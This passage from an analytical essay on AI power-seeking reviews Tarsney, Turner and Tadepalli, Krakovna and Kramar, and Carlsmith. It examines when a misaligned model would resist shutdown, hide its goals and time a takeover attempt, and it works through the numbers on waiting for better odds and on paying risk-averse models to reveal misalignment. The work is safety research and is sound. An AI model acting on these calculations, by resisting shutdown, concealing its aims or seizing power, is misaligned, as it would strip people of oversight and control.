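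### Options that every goal ranks the same way

Tarsney's framework partly avoids the question of luck, because some of its comparisons hold for each agent separately. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. The table gives his results for a choice between two positions.

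| What the better position offers | What a random agent does | Depends on treating outcomes alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose it | no |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to move in every direction | is certain to choose it | no |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and others besides | is at least as likely to choose it | yes |
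| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to move in every direction | is more likely to choose it | yes |

The second row can be illustrated by an agent that can affect the probabilities of three outcomes. In a weak position it can raise any one of them to 40%, with 30% for each of the others. In a strong position it can raise any one to 80%, with 10% for each of the others. In either position it can also choose any mixture of the lotteries available there. If the agent values the outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, its highest expected value is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 in the weak position and 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 in the strong one. The strong position is better for every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes.

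This agent would accept up to a 35% risk of getting its worst outcome to move from the weak position to the strong one. If the values were 10, 10 and 0, it would accept only about 22%. So we can predict which position an agent prefers without knowing its goal, but not how much risk it would accept to get there.

The third row is weaker than it looks. Tarsney describes an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the up lottery with X and Y swapped, so going down offers an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers X to Y goes up and one that prefers Y to X goes down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either, just as it would be without the extra lottery.

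Tarsney argues that survival nearly always falls under the first two rows. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, and a surviving agent can get almost the same result by doing nothing. Free information works similarly, since an agent can always ignore it. These arguments don't require permuting anyone's values, and even Thorstad's kind pedestrian would prefer to have more ways to help, other things being equal.

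But real choices rarely have this form. Tarsney says that most if not all of them involve trade-offs, so one option seldom includes everything another offers. An agent that resists shutdown can't also bring about the outcome in which people still trust it. It might also dislike resisting. Tarsney notes that an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to power-seeking, in which case no such prediction is certain. He thinks an attraction is as likely as an aversion if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, but designers will try hard to make the aversion more likely.

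The ranking is most useful at the extreme of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power offers everything that any other position does, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for AI agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may have little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where seeking power carries great risks and rules out a quiet life. He does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will resemble randomly generated ones.

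### Retargeting a training process

Turner and colleagues left extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Turner and Tadepalli began this work by treating the whole training process as the decision rule. The process takes a reward function and produces a policy, usually with some randomness, and the policy then produces a history of actions and results. Retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy.

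As with other rules, simple retargetability requires a single permutation that always reverses the balance, which here is between two sets of histories that training might produce. Checking this therefore means working out what developers would get if they changed the reward function and ran training again.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the test to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They start with the opening move, for which there are five choices: up, down, left, right and jump. A simple learning algorithm tries moves for 100 rounds and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. If it explores at random in a fraction ε of rounds, it finds the best move with a probability of at least

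1 − (1 − ε/4)^100

With ε = 0.1, this is about 92%. Swapping the rewards of "down" and any other move therefore redirects the algorithm, so at least four times as many versions of the reward function lead it to choose one of the other four moves as "down".

The same method applies to leaving the first room. If each possible screen at step 1,000 has its own reward, an agent that reaches the best screen leaves the room for most versions of the reward function, because far more screens require the player to have left than not. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic reward with four numbers, one for each type of item. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, so there are three ways to redirect it away from the key.

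Actual learning algorithms may not be able to follow the reward there. Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 algorithm, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up even the first key. If it never reaches an item, changing the items' rewards doesn't change its training. DQN therefore stays in the first room under every such reward function and fails the test.

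They then describe an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. This step is informal. A player who leaves can finish with both items, so an algorithm that always found the highest total reward would leave whenever both rewards were positive. The result would then hold trivially, because no such reward function would keep it in the room.

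Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved Montezuma's Revenge, to be much more retargetable than DQN. This comparison is their main reason for expecting more capable training methods to be more retargetable. The expectation is plausible, but they base it on reasoning about a few algorithms and on published scores, not on training runs with permuted rewards.

They give a similar explanation for why reinforcement learning agents weren't dangerous in this way at the time. Optimal policies would already have resisted shutdown, but trained agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions required. On this view, we were safe because the agents were incompetent, and that would change as training improved.

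However, the test permutes the reward functions that developers might choose, and developers don't choose at random. A process that reliably produces dangerous outcomes when its reward function favors them will also produce harmless outcomes when its reward function favors those. Retargetability therefore makes a badly chosen reward function more harmful and a well-chosen one more useful. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results aren't worrying, including an AI system whose aims match ours and one that people can retarget only over its individual actions.

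### Goals that fit the training

A model might behave perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals that fit what the agent did in training. They represent goals as reward functions, and their "training-compatible goal set" contains the reward functions under which the agent's training behaviour was optimal.

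In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further unseen states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning that the agent can follow a policy that keeps returning to them. They prove that most training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown:

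1. Swapping rewards among unseen states doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training, so the new goal still belongs to the set.
2. Shutdown gives its reward once, whereas a recurrent state gives its reward again and again. If the agent cares enough about the future, the repeated visits add up to more than one.
3. Whenever shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than that of each such recurrent state.
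4. Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state better than shutdown.
5. With n such states, there are n different swaps, and the counting theorem gives a ratio of n to one.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can immediately enter a state and stay there forever. Its discounted visits to that state add up to 10. If shutdown gives a reward of 9 once and the state gives 0.5 per visit, staying is worth only 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 90 and shutdown 0.5. If the state is ten steps away, the discounted visits add up to more than one only when γ is above about 0.83. So an agent that cares more about the future has more states that a swap can make it choose over shutdown. With nine such states, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as shutting down for 90% of each orbit.

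Krakovna and Kramar's result improves on the original count because it shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself determine how a model will behave elsewhere. But the result relies on several strong assumptions, most of which they list.

The theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set. Thorstad rejects the second assumption, and nothing in the theorem supports it. In terms of the earlier table, the assumption means that the factor by which training favours harmless goals is 1 in states the agent hasn't visited.

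The count also treats the reward of an unseen state as free to take any value. Krakovna and Kramar begin with the idea that an agent learns to favour certain features of the world, but for simplicity they replace this with a reward for each state. An agent that wants coins wants them in new levels too, so randomly permuting the rewards of unseen states would produce goals that no such agent could have. The agent in CoinRun did learn the wrong goal, but it was a simple alternative to the right one, not an arbitrary assignment of values.

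The result requires that rewards not be negative. Suppose shutdown and two states in which the agent could stay have rewards of −1, −2 and −3 in some order. With γ = 0.9, staying alive returns at most −10 and shutdown at least −3, so the agent shuts down under all six assignments. The result also relies on counting the reward for shutdown only once. If the agent kept collecting it forever, as it does in the dead ends of the 2021 paper, swapping it with the reward of a state that the agent could visit only every other step might not make staying alive better. For instance, if shutdown has a reward of 10, that state 8 and the state in between 0, shutdown is still better after the swap, with an average reward of 8 against 5.

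The proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It seems necessary to assume the reverse too, that the agent couldn't have reached the new situation from a training state. If a door in a training level led to an unseen room, putting a large reward in that room would make it a mistake to walk past the door. The goal would then no longer fit the agent's behaviour in training, so the swap would not be allowed.

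### Turner's later reservations

Turner has since become more critical of how he presented his results. He now calls it unrealistic to assume that people who might specify a given utility function might equally specify any reassignment of its values. Thorstad points to the same gap.

Turner also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. Reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded action, and a system trained this way needn't end up pursuing reward or anything that reward was meant to measure. By his own account, the 2021 paper makes this mistake strongly and the 2022 paper less so. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point in a footnote to their paper, where they write that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that the network will optimise reward in new situations.

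Permuting the reward function changes what training reinforces, but it may not permute the model's goals in the same way, which weakens the link between a count over reward functions and what a trained model will do. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Even if they are right, a ratio of 99 to one among reward functions need not produce the same ratio among goals.

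Turner still considers the later theorem informative about agents that choose according to the results they care about, such as how many diamonds a plan produces. He thinks it might apply to realistic training, but he doesn't claim this for the theorem about optimal agents.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, without counting goals, that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A capable model with broad, misaligned goals would predict that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, so it would behave well during training and earn a high reward. The reward would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. Once the model detected that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

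This argument replaces the random draw with a claim about which goals survive training. But a model that behaved well because it had good goals would earn the same reward, so training would reinforce those goals too. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that training won't remove misaligned goals once a model has them, but it doesn't establish how often models acquire them.

### What a test on language models would have to vary

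Thorstad offers some informal evidence from GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up its research, it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

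The exchange suggests that the model didn't take a badly worded goal literally, whereas the arbitrary goals in the theorems would require a literal reading. But it is one conversation about a hypothetical case, and the wording of the question made it fairly clear which answer was acceptable. The exchange is evidence that the model understands the moral objection. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and motivation is what matters when a model acts.

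A test of retargetability would have to keep the situation fixed and change the goal. For instance, experimenters could let a model choose between the status quo and two outcomes that require power, tell it which option is worth 10 points, which 5 and which 0, and try all six assignments. A model that maximises points would gain power in four of them. A model that keeps the status quo whatever the points, like the rule that always picks death in the Pac-Man case, would gain power in none.

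An experiment that measures how often a model resists shutdown while pursuing a single goal tests only one member of the orbit. A rate of 90% would be alarming in itself, but it could come from either a model whose behaviour depends on its goal or one that resists shutdown whatever its goal is. Only the first kind of model is retargetable, and the two kinds call for different remedies.

Experimenters could test the Dreamland objection by leaving out the points and offering ten harmless alternatives instead of one. If the model then gained power much less often, the number of outcomes would matter to its choices, as the counting argument supposes. If its behaviour hardly changed, counting outcomes would predict its choices poorly.

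Changing the instructions tests only whether users can redirect a trained model. Turner and Tadepalli's criterion is about training, so testing it would require training separate models on permuted versions of the same reward function and counting how many learned to seek power.

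## What follows for a misaligned model that dislikes risk?

A misaligned model that dislikes risk still has a use for more resources, but it won't necessarily try to take over to get them. Whether it tries depends on what it gets if it cooperates, what it would have left after a failed attempt, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how quickly extra resources lose value for it.

### The usual argument, premise by premise

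The argument that a misaligned model would seek power usually runs like this:

1. The model has a goal that its developers didn't intend.
2. Power, meaning control over resources and people, would help with almost any goal.
3. The model will therefore try to gain power.
4. If it can't succeed yet, it will hide its aims until it can.

These steps form the middle of a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He argues that misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy will be much easier to build than aligned ones, that some of them will seek power, and that humanity will eventually lose control altogether.

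The table shows what happens to each premise if the model is risk-averse in resources.

| Premise | Does it hold for a risk-averse model? | What we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| It has an unintended goal | It may, since a model can dislike risk and have almost any goal | How far the goal departs from what people want |
| Power would help | Yes, as long as it always prefers more resources to less | Nothing more |
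| It will try to gain power | Only if the attempt beats its best safe option | Its payoffs from cooperation and failure, its chance of success, its curvature |
| It will hide and wait | Only if waiting beats both acting now and revealing its goal | How its chances will change, and what people offer for the truth |

The first premise is weaker than it sounds. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but nobody would expect it to overthrow anyone. He suggests two stronger senses of misalignment that could support the argument. In the first, the agent cares far too little about people losing control. In the second, which he calls "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh that loss.

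The second premise still holds because it compares having more power with having less, all else being equal. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith says that a misbehaving agent will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep power. An attempt at takeover doesn't keep other things equal, because the agent may lose what it already has.

Suppose a model has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. It can cooperate and receive $394 for certain, or attempt a takeover that has a 50% chance of an unlimited prize and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The model cooperates, but it would attempt the takeover if α or the certain payment were low enough, or if the chance of success or the payoff after failure were high enough.

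| Change | Utility of cooperating | Expected utility of the attempt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.50 | cooperates |
| The chance of success is 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | attempts takeover |
| Failure also leaves it with $394 | 0.98 | 0.99 | attempts takeover |
| Cooperation pays only $50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | attempts takeover |
| α is 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.50 | attempts takeover |

In all five rows the model would like more money.

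### Carlsmith's prerequisites for rational takeover

Carlsmith has also listed what has to be true before an AI system would rationally try to take over the world:

- It can make plans, and planning is what drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
- It behaves consistently enough to carry out a plan once it has chosen one.
- The plans it considers include takeover.
- Some part of its motivation concerns results in the world.
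- It cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and be of use. Someone who wants coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a coup that takes a month.
- All things considered, it prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative.

Risk aversion bears mainly on the last of these, which Carlsmith divides into five factors. Four of them already appear in the break-even calculation: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, u(c); how much it values success, u(W); how bad failure would be for it, u(f); and its chance of success, p. The fifth is inhibition, meaning how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. If we write k for this dislike and count it only when the takeover succeeds, the AI makes the attempt if

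p × (u(W) − k) + (1 − p) × u(f) > u(c)

Only an aversion k worth almost a trillion dollars would stop a risk-neutral model that has $800 safely and is certain to gain a trillion dollars if it attempts takeover. For the CARA model with α = 0.01, a safe $800 already gives a utility of 0.9997 out of a possible 1, so an aversion of 0.0004 is enough to stop it even if takeover is sure to succeed. That is about the utility the same model would get from four cents if it had nothing. If the model thinks it has only a 95% chance of getting the $800, the aversion has to be about as large as the utility of its first $5.

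This makes Thorstad's "rapid swamping" much less likely in such a model, because takeover would add so little. But the model has to have the aversion, and the aversion has to apply to every route the model could take. Carlsmith describes the worry that a very capable system would find a route its inhibitions don't cover, such as a deception it doesn't count as lying. An aversion to people losing control would be harder to get around than an aversion to particular methods, because every takeover has that result.

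According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk assumes that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high probability of success and by many different routes. If so, the harm from failure hardly matters, and the system can choose a route that none of its inhibitions forbids, so even a slight preference for the results of takeover is enough for it to choose takeover. A system that wants a single paperclip could therefore end up conquering the world to make sure of it. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive.

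Carlsmith thinks that once success is far from certain, we have to ask how bad failure would be for the system and how much it would gain. He adds that the value of a takeover depends on how it happens. Someone might enjoy being given a flourishing kingdom but not want one they had to destroy with nuclear weapons to get. Sharing the spoils with other AI systems also reduces the prize. A less valuable prize deters a risk-neutral model more than it deters a CARA model, which values a thousandth of a vast prize almost as much as all of it.

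For the same reason, a risk-averse model might join someone else's takeover for a modest fee. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers that such a model cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it rejects the outsider's offer even if that offer is the whole universe. An offer that seems to come from an outsider might also be a test. This protection fails if the model trusts the outsider more than its developers.

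### A model that expects modification or shutdown

A model has nothing to lose by attempting a takeover if it gets nothing by cooperating and is certain that its developers will soon change its goals or switch it off, so it will accept any chance of success. If the CARA model thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will modify it and take back a promised $394, it will attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success.

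People don't necessarily have to promise the model survival, because a model that wants paperclips loses little by being shut down after it has spent its money on them. If it can spend $394 before the shutdown, and would lose it by rebelling, the usual calculation applies again. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying a near-term lump sum for one-off actions such as revealing misalignment, which suits a model with a short future.

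One critic of the proposal notes that a cooperating model also faces a continuing risk that people will cut off its resources, through error or a change of policy. Over many years this risk could exceed the one-time risk of an escape. Thornley replied that a CARA model acts as if it were short-sighted, since it cares about little beyond its next $400. Suppose it earns $10 a day and there is a 10% chance each year that its pay stops. The chance of losing its pay is about 1.1% over the 40 days it needs to earn $400, and 88% over 20 years. An escape would therefore have to be very safe to be worth trying. This reply assumes that the model keeps the benefit of what it has already earned. If people could undo everything it had achieved, each new year would put all of it at risk.

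Another critic argues that an AI that "wakes up" will know that rival systems may be waking up elsewhere, so doing nothing isn't safe. A rival that is likely to seize everything reduces the value of cooperating, as do developers who are likely to break their promises. But if the rival would probably defeat a takeover attempt too, it also reduces the value of attempting one.

### The case for modest, likely gains

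The argument that a risk-averse model would cooperate applies to any model whose utility has a ceiling, not only to one with CARA utility. Suppose failure has utility 0, the ceiling is 1, and an affordable payment gives the model utility b. If it has a chance q of receiving the payment, cooperating is worth q × b. A takeover that succeeds with probability p is worth at most p, so the model cooperates whenever q × b is larger than p. For example, if an affordable payment gives it 90% of the utility of owning everything, and it thinks it has a 60% chance of being paid, it refuses every takeover with less than a 54% chance of success.

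This covers a wide class of models, including many whose preferences no simple formula describes. But it excludes risk-averse models that no affordable payment comes close to satisfying, such as one with square-root utility.

Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion in resources is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Thorstad's explanation is instead that most people find ruling the world unappealing. Human restraint is therefore only weak evidence of how a model would behave if it disliked risk but had no objection to ruling.

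The model may also have good options without any special payment scheme. A reader of Carlsmith's post argued that an AI could sell its labour and spend the proceeds on whatever it wanted, while a war would be costly and others, including other AI systems, would fight back. In Carlsmith's terms, such an AI would be fairly satisfied without a takeover. The argument holds only if the legal system lets AI systems own property and remains stronger than any one of them.

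### The case that it merely waits

The opposing argument is consistent with all of this, but it concerns what the model will do when its chances improve. Suppose, with numbers invented to illustrate the timing, that its chance of a successful takeover is 1% now, 10% after a year, 50% after two, 90% after three and 99.99% after four. Each year there is also some chance that people modify or replace the model.

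An unpaid model gets nothing unless it takes over, so it chooses the year that gives it the best overall chance of success. Its attitude to risk doesn't affect this choice because there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose it has a 50% chance of lasting through each year unchanged, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it makes its attempt after two years. Waiting two years then gives it a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for one year and 11% for three.

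By comparison, suppose a CARA model with α = 0.01 has $800, which it would lose in a failed takeover but still benefit from if people modified it. It attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is above 99.97%, so it always waits for the fourth year.

| Chance of lasting each year unchanged | When the unpaid model acts | Chance that it takes over | Chance that people see it fail | Chance that the paid, risk-averse model takes over |
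|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | 1% | 99% | under 0.001% |
| 15% | after one year | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | after two years | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 70% | after three years | 31% | 3% | 24% |
| 95% | after four years | 81% | under 0.01% | 81% |

The paid model never has the better chance of taking over, since the unpaid one already picks the best time to try. But if people rarely modify their models, the two are equally likely to succeed, and dislike of risk only determines how they behave in the meantime. The paid model's attempts almost never fail, so people would get almost no warning from failed attempts.

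Real systems may not time their attempts this carefully. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait*, one reader expected some systems to try to break out early whether or not it was rational, and others to wait even when waiting was a mistake. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would act quite rationally, and that weaker systems would make reckless attempts before then. On that view, people might still get some early warnings, but from systems that don't follow this calculation.

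### Would risk aversion remove the warnings?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked Thornley and MacAskill whether their proposal simply removes "warning shots", so that an AI rebels only when nobody can stop it. MacAskill replied that an AI that accepted payment for compelling evidence of its own or another system's misalignment would have a similar effect to a warning shot, without the damage.

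In a discussion forum comment on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader suggested that people might prefer AI systems to be risk-seeking, because an early takeover attempt with little chance of success could benefit humanity on balance by exposing the danger. A cautious system might instead do nothing or accept deals until AI systems were able to take over.

Thornley made three replies. First, a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, which is a considerable risk to take on purpose. Second, an attempt would have to get quite far before it convinced anyone, and by then its chance of success would probably be higher. Third, people might dismiss a failed attempt as one company's mistake, or never hear of it. Risk-averse systems, by contrast, could be paid to reveal misalignment, report security flaws, monitor other systems and do safety research.

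The invented figures support part of this reply. The top row, where the model is almost certain it will be replaced, is the only one in which warnings are frequent and attempts are unlikely to succeed. In the 50% row, an attempt is as likely to succeed as to fail.

The commenter still thought that people would take "the AI tried to take over and failed" much more seriously than complicated evidence obtained through a deal. But he would choose risk-averse AI systems over risk-neutral ones, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how convincing paid confessions would be. Thornley suggested making the confessions easy to repeat. Anyone with access to a model could give it money, promise that it would face no consequences, and instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned, risk-averse model would spend it on something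 else.

The commenter also worried that cautious models might never take deals, and the CARA function gives some support to this worry. Suppose a model with secure wages is offered $100 to spend as it likes, but how it spends the money will reveal its goal. It fears that people will then stop its wages, though it will already have spent the $100. The table shows how much of this risk the model will accept.

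| Wages it could lose | Largest chance of losing them at which it takes the $100 |
|---|---|
| $100 | any chance below 100% |
| $394 | 3.4% |
| $800 | 0.06% |

Wages high enough to prevent rebellion thus also make the model reluctant to reveal itself for a small reward, unless it is nearly certain that people will keep paying it afterwards. A larger reward helps if it is large compared with the wages. With $800 in wages at stake, the model accepts a risk of up to about 5% of losing them for $500, and any risk short of certainty for $800. The commenter argued that the model has reason to doubt that its wages would continue, because developers may not want to deploy a model that openly takes deals, and may keep retraining until they have one that doesn't. He added that this might select for more worrying motives.

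Even without this fear, a model that reveals its goal gives up its chance of a later takeover. It will reveal its goal for $100 if it puts that chance below 63%, and for $500 if it puts it below 99.3%. The payment it needs rises without limit as its estimate approaches 100%. Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker systems, which people can still make deals with, will help align the stronger ones.
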